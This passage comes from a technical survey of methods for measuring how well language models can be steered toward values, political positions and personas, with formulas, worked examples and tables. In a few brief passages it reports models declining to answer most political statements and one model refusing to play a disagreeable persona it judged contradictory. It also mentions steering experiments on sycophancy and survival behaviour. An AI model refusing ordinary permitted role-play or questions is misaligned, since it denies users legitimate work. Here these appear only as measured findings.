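$$P(\text{avoids } i) = \frac{e^{\alpha_i(\theta - \beta_i)}}{1 + e^{\alpha_i(\theta - \beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general tendency to avoid questions, $\beta_i$ is the value of $\theta$ at which a model is equally likely to avoid or answer item $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the item separates evasive models from others. With $\alpha_i = 1$, a model with $\theta$ two units above $\beta_i$ avoids the item 88% of the time, and one two units below avoids it 12% of the time. The second stage uses only the remaining answers. It estimates a separate left–right score and allows the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" to differ between items.

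Wachter and colleagues applied this two-stage model to free-text responses to 105 political statements. GPT-3.5 avoided answering 92.55% of them, but only 0.42% after fine-tuning toward liberal views and 1.66% after fine-tuning toward conservative views. A simple comparison would therefore mix a change in opinion with a large change in willingness to answer. The two-stage model separates these changes, but it cannot recover the answers GPT-3.5 did not give. The unsteered model's political score was based on about eight statements per run, which may have been the less contentious ones. The study was a pilot and relied on another language model to classify the responses.

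Missing answers can also bias measurements of milder forms of steering. Williams and colleagues compared versions of a small model that others had fine-tuned on Reddit posts from different groups. The liberal version gave unusable answers 14.4% of the time and the conservative version 7.0%. If half of the liberal version's usable answers agree with a statement, its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 43% to 57%, depending on what the missing answers would have been. Reporting that range is safer than dropping the missing answers without comment.

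### The same model in different formats

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto steered models toward demographic groups and countries, then compared the models' answers with people's answers to political surveys and to new questions about which books they would read. They measured error as total variation distance, where 0 is a perfect match. They collected the models' answers as token probabilities, as percentages the models stated, and as 30 simulated answers written in a row.

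| Model | Verbalized percentages | 30 answers in a row | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

An even split would have had an error of 0.363. Every model did worse than that on token probabilities and better in the other two formats. The format also changed the ranking. Of the three models with a full set of results, GPT-4 was the best when it wrote percentages and the worst when the researchers read its token probabilities. Much of GPT-4's error on token probabilities came from overconfidence, since flattening the probabilities reduced the error to 0.273. The same correction barely helped Llama 3, whose error was still 0.469.

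Meister and colleagues also compared steering with a persona prompt alone to steering with a persona prompt plus the group's real answer distributions for five similar questions. Adding these examples helped every model except GPT-3.5 match the group's answers more closely. The examples also reduced stereotyping. With only a persona, simulated Democrats said they were "very likely" to read a given book 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real Democrats. But because the examples give the model data about the group, the better match shows what a tester can achieve with survey data, not how much the model could infer from the group's name.

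### What newer work recommends

The largest recent comparison is by Ahnert and colleagues, who collected 32 million simulated answers from ten open models in eight formats and compared them with surveys from the United States and Germany. Restricting the model to a valid option and nothing else was the best format overall for predicting one person's answer. Having the model state percentages was the most reliable way to match the distribution of answers within a group. However, no format was significantly better than token probabilities at matching groups' votes in the 2016 US election.

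The formats also differed in stability. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the order of the options and swapped letters for full text, then measured agreement between the versions on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 with ordinary token probabilities, 0.60 with percentages, 0.74 with a restricted choice and 0.76 with free text that the model then classified. Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities to simulate survey answers.

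Liu and colleagues found that the top answer in a model's verbalized percentages differed from the top answer in its token probabilities on 37% of World Values Survey questions, even when both prompts named the same group. The percentages matched the spread of human opinion better than the token probabilities did, but the two were about equally good at identifying a group's most common answer. A model may therefore score well on its percentages yet give different answers when asked to respond as a member of the group.

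In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) show the same gap in a task that involves no opinions. They told a small Qwen model that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005 and asked it for one flip. The model gave heads a probability of 0.678, although it could usually state such distributions correctly. Larger models did no better on unfamiliar kinds of distribution, and the best fix that required no further training removed only 19% of the error.

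Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions, with the weight chosen so that the top answer usually follows the token probabilities. Across six models, this raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the distance from human opinion grew from 28.8% to 33.8%. The average is useful for simulating a survey, but reporting the two formats separately is more informative for measuring steerability, because a persona may change the percentages without changing the choices.

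Models that reason before answering add another difficulty. The probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is now an average over all the reasoning texts $r$ that the model might write:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$$

Token probabilities read after one piece of reasoning give only $P(a \mid q, r)$, the probability of answer $a$ given question $q$ and that particular reasoning $r$. If the reasoning has already reached an answer, these probabilities are little more informative than a single sampled answer. The tester has to generate the reasoning many times and average the results, or ask the model for percentages. The same two options remain when a provider doesn't return token probabilities.

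In Ahnert and colleagues' tests, reasoning did not reliably improve how well models matched human groups, and sometimes made the match worse. They tested only two reasoning models, Qwen 3 8B and 32B. None of these format comparisons includes the strongest current models, so anyone testing one of those models should first run a small comparison of answer formats on it.

### How format can hide or imitate steering

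A steering prompt can change a format bias, for example by making the model less certain and so more likely to pick the first option. Subtracting the default answers from the steered ones does not remove a bias that changes in this way. This matters more for measuring steering than for measuring default profiles because steering effects are often small.

Williams and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini, a small model, questions from the World Values Survey with the answer scale both in its original order and reversed. On a common scale from 0 to 1, reversing the order moved the average answer by about 0.20. That is about five times the gap between the liberal and conservative personas, which was 0.04 in the original order and −0.01 in the reversed one. These averages combine questions that point in different political directions, so they do not measure ideology.

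A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model picks whichever option comes first with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise agrees with a statement with probability $p$. It then agrees with probability $\lambda + (1-\lambda)p$ when "agree" comes first, and $(1-\lambda)p$ when "agree" comes last. Let steering with a persona leave $p$ at 0.5, so the model's position does not change, but raise $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.4.

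| | "Agree" first | "Agree" last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| Steered | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Apparent effect | +15 points | −15 points | 0 |

A tester who used only the first order would report a 15-point success. Reversing the order changes the result to a 15-point failure, and averaging the two results removes the effect.

The same bias can hide real movement. If $\lambda$ is 0.8 throughout and steering raises $p$ from 30% to 70%, measured agreement rises by only 8 points in each order and on average. In this simple model, the gap between the two orders equals $\lambda$, so the tester can recover $p$ by dividing the "agree last" figure by $1-\lambda$. Real models have other biases too, but a large gap between orders still means the average may understate the effect.

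### A minimum protocol

These checks are cheap compared with the errors they catch:

1. Use each order of the options equally often, with the same orders for the default and steered prompts. Reverse ordered scales and shuffle unordered lists. Report the effect in each order as well as the average.
2. Include reversed statements, such as "fuel taxes are too low" alongside "fuel taxes are too high". If steering raises agreement with both, the persona has probably made the model more agreeable.
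3. Measure the effect in at least two formats. For a group, verbalized percentages and sampled answers make a good pair. For an assistant that gives advice, one of the two should be free text.
4. Report refusals and unusable answers separately for the default and for each target, with the range of results that the missing answers allow.

Smaller effects need more samples to detect. With 500 answers before steering and 500 after, the standard error of the difference on one question is about 3 percentage points when answers are evenly split, so a 4-point change could easily be noise. If an effect appears in only one format, the tester should report it as a result for that format.

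## Scoring movement toward a target

The simplest score for steering is the raw change, such as 30 percentage points when a model's agreement with cautious statements rises from 60% to 90%. It doesn't account for how much room the model had to move, how much caution the user wanted, or whether other views changed too. Miehling and colleagues try to make movement comparable between models with their steerability index. The goal-space framework of Chang and colleagues accounts for the target and for changes in other views.

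### The steerability index

Miehling and colleagues, at IBM, used a public Anthropic dataset of first-person statements, each labelled as typical or untypical of someone with a given trait or outlook. They chose 32 dimensions, including agreeableness, political liberalism and the belief that the ends justify the means. The steering prompt opens with "You abide by the following principles" and lists $k$ statements from one end of a dimension, where $k$ is the *steering budget*. The model then answers yes or no when asked whether it would say another statement from the same dimension. Half of the test statements come from each end, which helps cancel out any tendency to answer yes.

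The answers give the model's *evaluation profile*, an estimate of how likely it is to answer in the positive direction. For each dimension the estimate is a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. Its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, work as running totals of positive and negative answers, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Each answer adds

$$\delta = 2(c - 0.5)$$

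to one of the totals, where $c$ is the confidence of the statement's label, from 0.5 to 1. The label of "I am cold and aloof" has a confidence of 0.976, so a model that answers no adds 0.95 to $\alpha$ for agreeableness. A statement with a label no better than a coin toss adds nothing.

Miehling and colleagues also work out two *maximally steered profiles*, which are the profiles the model would have if every answer were positive, $\hat{p}^+$, or negative, $\hat{p}^-$. With $p$ as the default profile, $p_k^+$ and $p_k^-$ as the profiles after steering up or down with $k$ statements, and $W$ as the Wasserstein distance, the indices are

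$$\gamma_k^+ = \frac{W(p, \hat{p}^+) - W(p_k^+, \hat{p}^+)}{W(\hat{p}^+, \hat{p}^-)} \qquad \gamma_k^- = \frac{W(p, \hat{p}^-) - W(p_k^-, \hat{p}^-)}{W(\hat{p}^+, \hat{p}^-)}$$

The numerator is how much closer steering brought the model to the target end of the scale, and the denominator is the length of the scale. The index is negative if the model moved the wrong way. For profiles built from the same questions, the Wasserstein distance to either extreme is the difference between the two means, so the index can be computed from the means alone. Suppose the default mean is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If steering up raises it to 0.9, the distance to the top falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the upward index is 0.3. If steering down lowers it to 0.4, the distance to the bottom falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the downward index is 0.2.

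A model that starts at 0.95 can gain at most 0.05, however obedient it is. Miehling and colleagues describe their index as movement relative to the model's *steering capacity*, the distance left to the end of the scale, but the formula divides by the whole scale. Two models can therefore get the same low index for opposite reasons:

| Default | After steering up | Index | Room available | Share of room used |
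|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 75% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 80% |
| 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 10% |

With a single steering statement, Meta's Llama 3 8B had an average index of 0.22 upward and 0.56 downward, and IBM's Granite 7B had 0.05 and 0.16. Miehling and colleagues conclude that models tend to be easier to steer down than up, but Llama's smaller upward index mostly reflects a lack of room to move up. Many of the 32 dimensions are traits that chat models already profess, such as an interest in science, and Llama's default averages about 0.75 across all 32. It therefore had roughly 0.25 of room above and 0.75 below, and it used nearly 90% of its upward room and about 75% of its downward room. Granite's default averages about 0.68, and it used only about 15% and 24%, so it was hard to steer even where it had room to move. These percentages are rough because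 the published indices average over four groups of dimensions, while the defaults here average over all 32.

The share of room used becomes unstable near the ends of the scale. If the default is 0.95, an error of 0.02 in the steered profile changes the share by 40 percentage points. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are an alternative with no ceiling. On that scale, moving from 0.95 to 0.99 is as large a change as moving from 0.50 to 0.84, but they also magnify small errors near the ends. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) used changes in log-odds to look for resistance that lack of room cannot explain. In 44% of the triage dilemmas where a model had no default preference between two options, the model was significantly easier to push toward one than the other.

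The index also covers only one dimension at a time, because each statement in the dataset is labeled for a single dimension. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a prompt for conscientiousness also made the model more conservative.

### Slopes and success rates

Researchers who steer through activations can vary the strength of the intervention, and they often report the slope of the model's response against that strength. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) applies a steering vector at several strengths, averages the model's preference for the target behaviour at each one, and fits a straight line. If the average log-odds of the target answer are 0.5, 1.1 and 1.7 at strengths 0, 1 and 2, the slope is 0.6. As long as the response is close to a straight line, the model's default preference does not affect the slope. If the model responds to mild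 steering but breaks down under strong steering, the slope can be near zero.

Averages can also hide failures on individual questions. If steering raises the score by 1 on 70 questions and lowers it by 1 on 30, the average gain is still 0.4. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore reports both the slope and the fraction of test items that move the wrong way. Subtracting one value's score from another's also loses information. *Model vs. User* (2026) uses this difference to track trade-offs between two values, and notes that a shift could come from one value rising, the other falling, or both.

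Binary accuracy, the coarsest of these scores, is the share of answers that pass some test, such as picking the option that matches the target. It gives the same score to a response that barely passes and one that goes much too far, and it is affected by biases from the answer format. When *Less is Enough* (2026) tested steering on sycophancy and survival behaviour, the model's preference for option A inflated ordinary accuracy. A measure designed to resist that bias rose more gradually as steering grew stronger.

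### Distance to a target in several dimensions

Chang and colleagues treat a request as a move in a *goal space*, where each axis is a measurable property on a scale from 0 to 1. The starting text is at $z_0$, the user wants $z^*$, and the model's output lands at $\hat{z}$. *Steering error* is the straight-line distance between the last two:

$$E = \lVert z^* - \hat{z} \rVert$$

They then split the miss into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it. If $u$ is the requested direction, scaled to length 1, then

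$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lvert (z^* - \hat{z})\cdot u \rvert}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert} \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert (z^* - \hat{z}) - ((z^* - \hat{z})\cdot u)\,u \rVert}{\lVert \hat{z} - z_0 \rVert}$$

Miscalibration is how far the output overshot or fell short of the target, as a share of the requested movement. Orthogonality measures side effects: it is the movement perpendicular to the requested direction, as a share of the actual movement.

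Suppose a text starts at (0.5, 0.5) for reading difficulty and formality. The user wants it harder to read but no more formal, at (0.8, 0.5), and the model's version lands at (0.7, 0.7). That version is 0.1 short on difficulty and 0.2 too formal, so the steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.22$. The user asked for a move of 0.3, so miscalibration is $0.1/0.3 = 0.33$. The text moved $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.28$ in total, so orthogonality is $0.2/0.28 = 0.71$.

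Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual movements, here 45 degrees. The sine is also 0 when the output moves in exactly the opposite direction, so a low value doesn't prove success. For example, if the user asked for harder text and the output is easier to read, at (0.2, 0.5), orthogonality is 0 and only the miscalibration of 2 shows the mistake. A model can also avoid side effects by returning the text unchanged. Miscalibration has no sign, so stopping 0.1 short of the target and going 0.1 past it both give 0.33.

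### What the rewriting experiments found

Chang and colleagues tested these measures on 2,048 rewriting goals, 32 for each of 64 texts taken from news stories, Reddit posts, novels and television synopses. They scored four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They used fixed rules for this so that a scorer's mistakes would not look like the model's. Each goal changed three attributes and kept the fourth the same. The prompt added "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones, and the researchers sorted the scores into matching bands to avoid penalizing a model for the vagueness of those words.

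These targets are attributes of text rather than values, so a model could do well on them and still be hard to steer morally or politically. Results were poor even on these simpler targets. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Its median orthogonality of 0.718 was the best of any model on a single attempt, but it corresponds to moving about 46 degrees away from the requested direction, even though the prompt told the models not to change anything else. Larger models were better at judging how far to go, but side effects hardly improved. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

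Some of the error arose because certain attributes tend to change together. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B often made it more formal too. Its median error was 0.404 when a request moved the two attributes in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. Part of the error may also come from the scoring rules. A language model judging which of two versions was more formal agreed with the formality formula only 73% of the time, so a rewrite could satisfy an ordinary reader and still miss its target.

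More detailed prompts helped Llama 3.1 8B get the amount of change right but did little to reduce side effects. Best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the model writes $N$ versions and the tester keeps the one with the lowest steering error, worked better. With four attempts, the model's median error was 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. The model could therefore produce good rewrites but rarely did. Each doubling of $N$ lowered the error by at most 0.031, and the method needs a scorer that can identify the best version.

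Chang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs. This experiment used only difficulty and formality, and the model had to change one of the two. The figures are averages and aren't comparable with the medians above.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
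| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on steering error reduced that error by more than half but did not reduce average side effects. The two models that were each trained on a single component improved on that component and got worse on the other, which is a strong reason not to optimize either component alone.

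The researchers also report that training nearly closed the gap in orthogonality between requests that move both attributes in the same direction and requests that move them in opposite directions. The gap closed mainly because orthogonality got worse on the easier, same-direction requests, rising from 0.216 to 0.322. On opposite-direction requests it barely changed, going from 0.330 to 0.317.

### When the scores disagree

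The untrained model in that table has a better (lower) orthogonality score than the model trained on steering error, 0.147 against 0.160, but its steering error is far worse. The untrained model returned the source text unchanged for 13.2% of the prompts, which lowers orthogonality without any steering, and the trained model stopped doing this.

A hypothetical example shows how the other scores differ. Three models receive the same request as in the worked example, to move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.5). Binary accuracy counts an output as a pass if its difficulty is at least 0.65, and the index is calculated for difficulty only.

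| Model | Output | Passes | Index | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | (0.7, 0.7) | Yes | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Timid | (0.6, 0.5) | No | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Excessive | (1.0, 0.5) | Yes | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0 |

The drifting model scores better than the timid one on accuracy and the index, but worse on steering error. The excessive model has the highest index because the index increases with movement, regardless of where the user wanted the model to stop. Its other three scores are identical to the timid model's, although a user would correct the timid model by asking for more movement and the excessive one by asking for less. Reporting whether a model overshot or fell short distinguishes the two.

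### From text attributes to values

The arithmetic works for any set of axes, but measuring steering toward values requires several changes. The starting point can be the model's unsteered answers to the same questions instead of the source text. The axes also need a common scale. Chang and colleagues scaled each attribute so that the middle 95% of their source texts fell between 0 and 1, and value axes could be scaled the same way using the spread of human survey scores.

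Scoring is harder because no formula can measure how much benevolence a paragraph expresses. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used a language model to rate the 19 Schwartz values in each piece of advice, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.48. Random scoring error also makes steering look worse than it is. If the ratings of ten values each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, a perfectly steered model will appear to have a steering error of about 0.32. When the request is to change only one value, most of that error will count as a side effect because it comes from the other nine. Testers should therefore have the judge rate some responses several times to estimate its random error, and compare a sample of its ratings with human ratings to catch mistakes it makes consistently.

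Values also depend on one another in ways that these four text attributes need not. Centred Schwartz scores sum to zero, so a model cannot raise one without changing at least one of the other 18. If a model raises its raw rating of one value and changes nothing else, its orthogonality is 0.23 against a target that changes only that value's centred score. Centring the target in the same way as the answers avoids this problem.

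Schwartz's circle poses a deeper problem because portraying one value faithfully requires some movement in neighbouring values, such as power when the target is achievement. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) proposed a score that allows for this. They steered a model toward each of 20 values, measured the change in accuracy on the other 19, and weighted each change by the cosine of the angle between that value and the target on the circle. A rise in an adjacent value, 18 degrees away, is multiplied by 0.95, and a rise in the opposite value by −1. Steering methods with similar success on the target value differed widely on this score.

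Whether neighbouring values should also move depends on the request. If the target is a typical person who values achievement, the tester can use human data to estimate the expected change in power and include it in $z^*$. If a user wants advice that gives more weight to achievement but no more to power, the same change is a side effect. Models may also be unable to reach some targets, since *VALUEFLOW* found that models asked to express two opposed values tended to favour one of them. Sampling goals evenly across the space, as Chang and colleagues did, would produce many value profiles that nobody holds. Poole and Jahanbakhsh avoided this by choosing varied profiles from real survey respondents.

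Measuring miscalibration requires requesting shifts of different sizes. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) gave seven commercial models political framings at three levels of intensity. *Persona Dosing* (2026) requests specific scores on single traits such as sycophancy. It uses one set of questions to learn how strongly to steer for a given score, then checks on new questions how close the model comes to the requested score.

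A score for a whole value profile should also reflect how strongly each value is expressed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the order of a person's values with their order in the response. If someone's three relevant values rank first, second and third, a response rated 6, 2 and 1 on those values gets a perfect correlation of 1, and so does a response rated 4.1, 4.0 and 3.9. The researchers therefore added the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the relative weight given to each value and is 0 for a perfect match. Naming a few relevant values in the prompt raised the rank correlation from 0.131 to 0.372 and lowered the divergence from 0.176 to 0.141. However, when people rated a sample of the responses, the targeted values were only 0.19 points stronger on a six-point scale, so a large gain in rank correlation can reflect a change that readers hardly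 notice.

### Which scores to report

The steerability index is a reasonable way to compare how readily different models take on a named trait. It should be reported separately for each direction, because an average over both hides too much. The default score should appear beside it, along with the share of room used when there is enough room for that share to be stable. An auditor who wants to know whether users can push a model to an extreme position should report the final score, because a move from 0.95 to 0.99 may matter even though the index is only 0.04.

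If an assistant has to carry out specific adjustments, testers should rank it by steering error and use signed miscalibration and orthogonality to explain the result. They should also report how often the model left its answer essentially unchanged. When the target is a person's whole set of priorities, they should report a measure of size alongside rank correlation. When it is a group's spread of opinion, they should compare full distributions. Someone tuning a steering vector can use the slope and the fraction of questions that moved the wrong way.

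Binary accuracy is best reserved for requests with a clear pass-or-fail criterion, such as never recommending meat to a vegetarian. None of these scores measures abilities or values outside the chosen axes, so separate tests are needed to detect whether steering harms a model's reasoning.

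## Mapping how far a model can be moved

A single request shows how a model responds to only one requested strength. To find how far the model can be moved on a value, a tester asks for that value at several strengths in both directions and plots the strength of each answer against the strength requested. Pharmacologists use the same kind of graph, a dose-response curve, to see how an effect changes with the dose.

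Suppose a tester does this for tradition with three hypothetical models, scoring answers from −10 for strong opposition to +10 for strong support.

| Request | Graded model | One-sided model | Switch-like model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly reject | −6 | 1 | −6 |
| Slightly reject | −3 | 1 | −6 |
| No steering | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Slightly value | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Strongly value | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The lowest score is the floor and the highest is the ceiling. The one-sided model has a floor of 1, so its answers never oppose tradition. The other two models have the same floor and ceiling as each other, but the switch-like model can't give the answers of someone who is only mildly attached to tradition. This difference shows only in the step sizes, since a steerability index computed from the strongest requests would be identical for both.

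The tester should also record how many answers are usable at each strength. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), researchers injected gratitude or a lack of control into a model's activations. At the strongest setting, they could parse only 72% of the answers for gratitude and 77% for lack of control, so the far end of each curve describes only the answers they could parse.

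Another way to express range is to count the targets a model can reach. *Persona Dosing* set targets of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for each trait and dropped any outside the range found in calibration. This left 22 reachable targets for a Llama model, 20 for a Qwen model and 14 for a Gemma model.

### Scoring by rank in VALUEFLOW

*VALUEFLOW*, by Kim, Hyeon and colleagues at Seoul National University, maps ten models on 32 values. One way to score the answers is to have a judge model rate them from −10 to +10. To test this method, the researchers had several models rate 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value, then compared the ratings with scores derived from rankings.

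| | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between models on the same text | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest score | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Texts that some models scored positive and others negative | 48% | 29% |
| Average change after rewording the prompt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |

The models often disagreed about how strongly a text supported a value, but they agreed much more about which of two texts supported it more. Kim and colleagues therefore built a database of anchor texts for each value, with up to 10,000 texts per value. Models compared the texts in pairs, and a statistical model known as Plackett–Luce turned the results into scores. It treats a ranking of $k$ texts as a series of picks, with the most supportive text first:

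$$P(\pi) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{\theta_{\pi_j}}}{\sum_{l=j}^{k} e^{\theta_{\pi_l}}}$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the text in position $j$ and $\theta$ is a text's underlying strength. At each step, a text's chance of being picked next is proportional to $e^{\theta}$. If two texts differ by 1 in $\theta$, the stronger one ranks higher about 73% of the time.

The judge, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scores a new answer by ranking it against five anchors from different parts of the scale, and repeats this with three sets of anchors. The score is the value of $\theta$ that makes those rankings most likely, adjusted to the −10 to +10 scale. For example, an answer that ranks above anchors at −8, −4 and 0 but below anchors at 4 and 8 scores about 2.

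Ranking is the better method here, although the variance figures may exaggerate its advantage. Converting scores to a common scale can place most texts near the middle, which would reduce variance by itself. That wouldn't explain why ranking also produces fewer sign flips and agrees more closely with human labels. Even so, judges disagree about the direction of 29% of texts, which is a lot, so a score near zero means little. The researchers also fitted each value's scale separately, so a 5 for security is not necessarily as strong as a 5 for hedonism. It is therefore safer to compare models on the same value than to compare scores across values.

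### Which models and values moved

The steering prompts told each model that it was a person who strongly valued, slightly valued, slightly rejected or strongly rejected something, such as the welfare of people close to them. A second version gave the model three short texts that the user had supposedly written or agreed with and left it to infer the value. The models then answered 500 questions, 100 from each of five existing datasets.

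Kim and colleagues sorted the models into three groups:

- Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet moved little, especially when the prompt told them to reject a value.
- Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss and Mistral 3.1 moved clearly upward and moderately downward.
- Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved furthest in both directions, and moved substantially against benevolence and universalism.

The order was the same when the models had to infer the value from sample texts, but the extreme shifts were smaller. Gemma 3 was both a test subject and the judge, so its place in the top group needs checking with another judge. All ten models date from 2025 or shortly before, and their successors may belong in different groups.

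Scores for conformity and several moral foundations barely moved in either direction. Hedonism and most of the rights rose on request but were hard to lower. Security mostly moved down because its default score was already high. Many other Schwartz values and duties moved substantially in both directions.

Some of these limits depended on how the request was worded. When the prompt directly asked for a rejection of conformity, the average score was still +4.7, but it fell to −1.7 when the prompt asked for a rejection of conformity's two components, following rules and avoiding upsetting others. For benevolence, the direct and indirect requests gave similar floors of −3.3 and −3.7. A floor measured with one wording may therefore not be the lowest score a model can reach, so testers should try at least one other wording before calling a position unreachable.

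### Asking for several values at once

A model that can reach two positions separately may be unable to combine them. Kim and colleagues tested pairs of values and found that similar ones combined roughly additively. If the prompt asked for one strongly and the other slightly, the answers reflected that ratio. Opposed values were harder to combine. When the prompt asked a model to reject both, one score often fell sharply while the other barely moved or rose slightly.

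When the prompt specified five values, it asked the model to strongly favor one, slightly favor two, slightly reject one and strongly reject one. The strongly favored value dominated the answers, and the rejected values usually weakened without turning negative. For example, when the prompt asked for strong universalism and strong rejection of benevolence, benevolence moved only to about neutral. When universalism was the dominant value, conformity could fall even if the prompt asked for slightly more of it.

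The lowest and highest levels a model reaches when each value is tested separately overstate the range of whole profiles it can reach. Five values at four strengths each make 1,024 combinations, too many to test in full for most purposes. Testers can instead sample profiles that real people hold and report which ones the model fails to match.

Prompts also moved the model further than changes to its activations did. On Qwen3 32B, the team added and subtracted an activation direction for each Schwartz value at a range of strengths, and reported the largest effect in each direction. Some values shifted, but control was limited overall. A small add-on trained to convert a value into input for the model also had a weak effect. These tests used only one model, and other activation methods may work better.

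### Political range under 200,000 personas

Bernardelle and colleagues mapped the political range of seven open models by having them imitate different people. Each model took the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a historian from Ankara. The researchers measured coverage, the share of the compass where at least some of these personas landed.

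Coverage of the political compass rose with model size, from 35% for Llama 3.1 8B to 49% for the 70B version, and from 14% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 37% for the 72B version. Most personas still landed in the left-libertarian quadrant. Coverage can make a model look more flexible than it usually is. The average distance of Llama's personas from their common centre was slightly smaller for the 70B model (1.45) than for the 8B model (1.52), so the larger model's extra coverage came from a minority of outlying personas.

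The researchers then added either "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description. The table shows the average shift in points on axes that run from −10 to +10. Positive numbers mean a move to the right or toward authoritarianism.

| Model | Economic, right-authoritarian label | Social, right-authoritarian label | Economic, left-libertarian label | Social, left-libertarian label |
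|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label moved all seven models in the intended direction on both axes. The left-libertarian label moved them all toward the libertarian end, but three of the four small models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, moved right on economics instead of left. All three large models moved left, as intended. The personas mostly started on the left-libertarian side, so they had less room to move in that direction than in the other. The pattern does not establish that size itself widens range, because there were only seven models and the large and small versions may also differ in training.

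The team tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, with 100 personas. It moved in the requested direction under both labels, and visibly further under the right-authoritarian one. The sample is too small to estimate the model's range.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) uses a score that could help with such comparisons. The score is the share of statements on which the model's most common answer moves toward the assigned quarter of the compass. Random answering scores 0.50, and so does always favouring the same answer position, so a tester can tell real movement from a format effect. But the score doesn't measure how far each answer moved, so it can't replace a measure of range.

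### Personas with unusual combinations of views

Many people hold a view that is uncommon in their own group. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) call a persona *incongruous* if one of its traits makes another less likely in survey data. A liberal who wants higher military spending is one example. They combined demographic labels with 60 stances from the Pew polls and had seven models write statements as each persona. GPT-4 judged which side each statement supported, and a model's score was the share of its statements that supported the persona's view.

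| Topic | Usual combination | Unusual combination |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The average gap was 9.7 percentage points. Although the prompt stated the persona's view outright, the model sometimes argued for the view typical of the persona's group instead. People with views atypical of their group are common. In Pew's data, 44.5% of self-described liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most closely tied to the other side.

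GPT-3.5 had almost no gap on race or gender, but its statements were also the least varied of any model's. A model can therefore be steered to a position and still portray the people who hold it as all alike. A model's default answers also did not predict how far it could be steered. Models were easier to steer toward the side they had picked in multiple choice only 51.5% of the time.

The models in that study are now old, but work from 2026 suggests the same. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) presents a method designed for such personas and reports that the model still often collapses conflicting views into a single consistent outlook. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a model refused to play a neurotic, disagreeable accountant on the grounds that the combination was contradictory.

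*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that more specific personas did not reliably match people better, and that models could simulate some combinations of attributes much better than others with the same number of attributes. Testers therefore have to check the combinations that matter, because a model that can simulate each trait separately may not be able to simulate them together.

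### When the request becomes more specific

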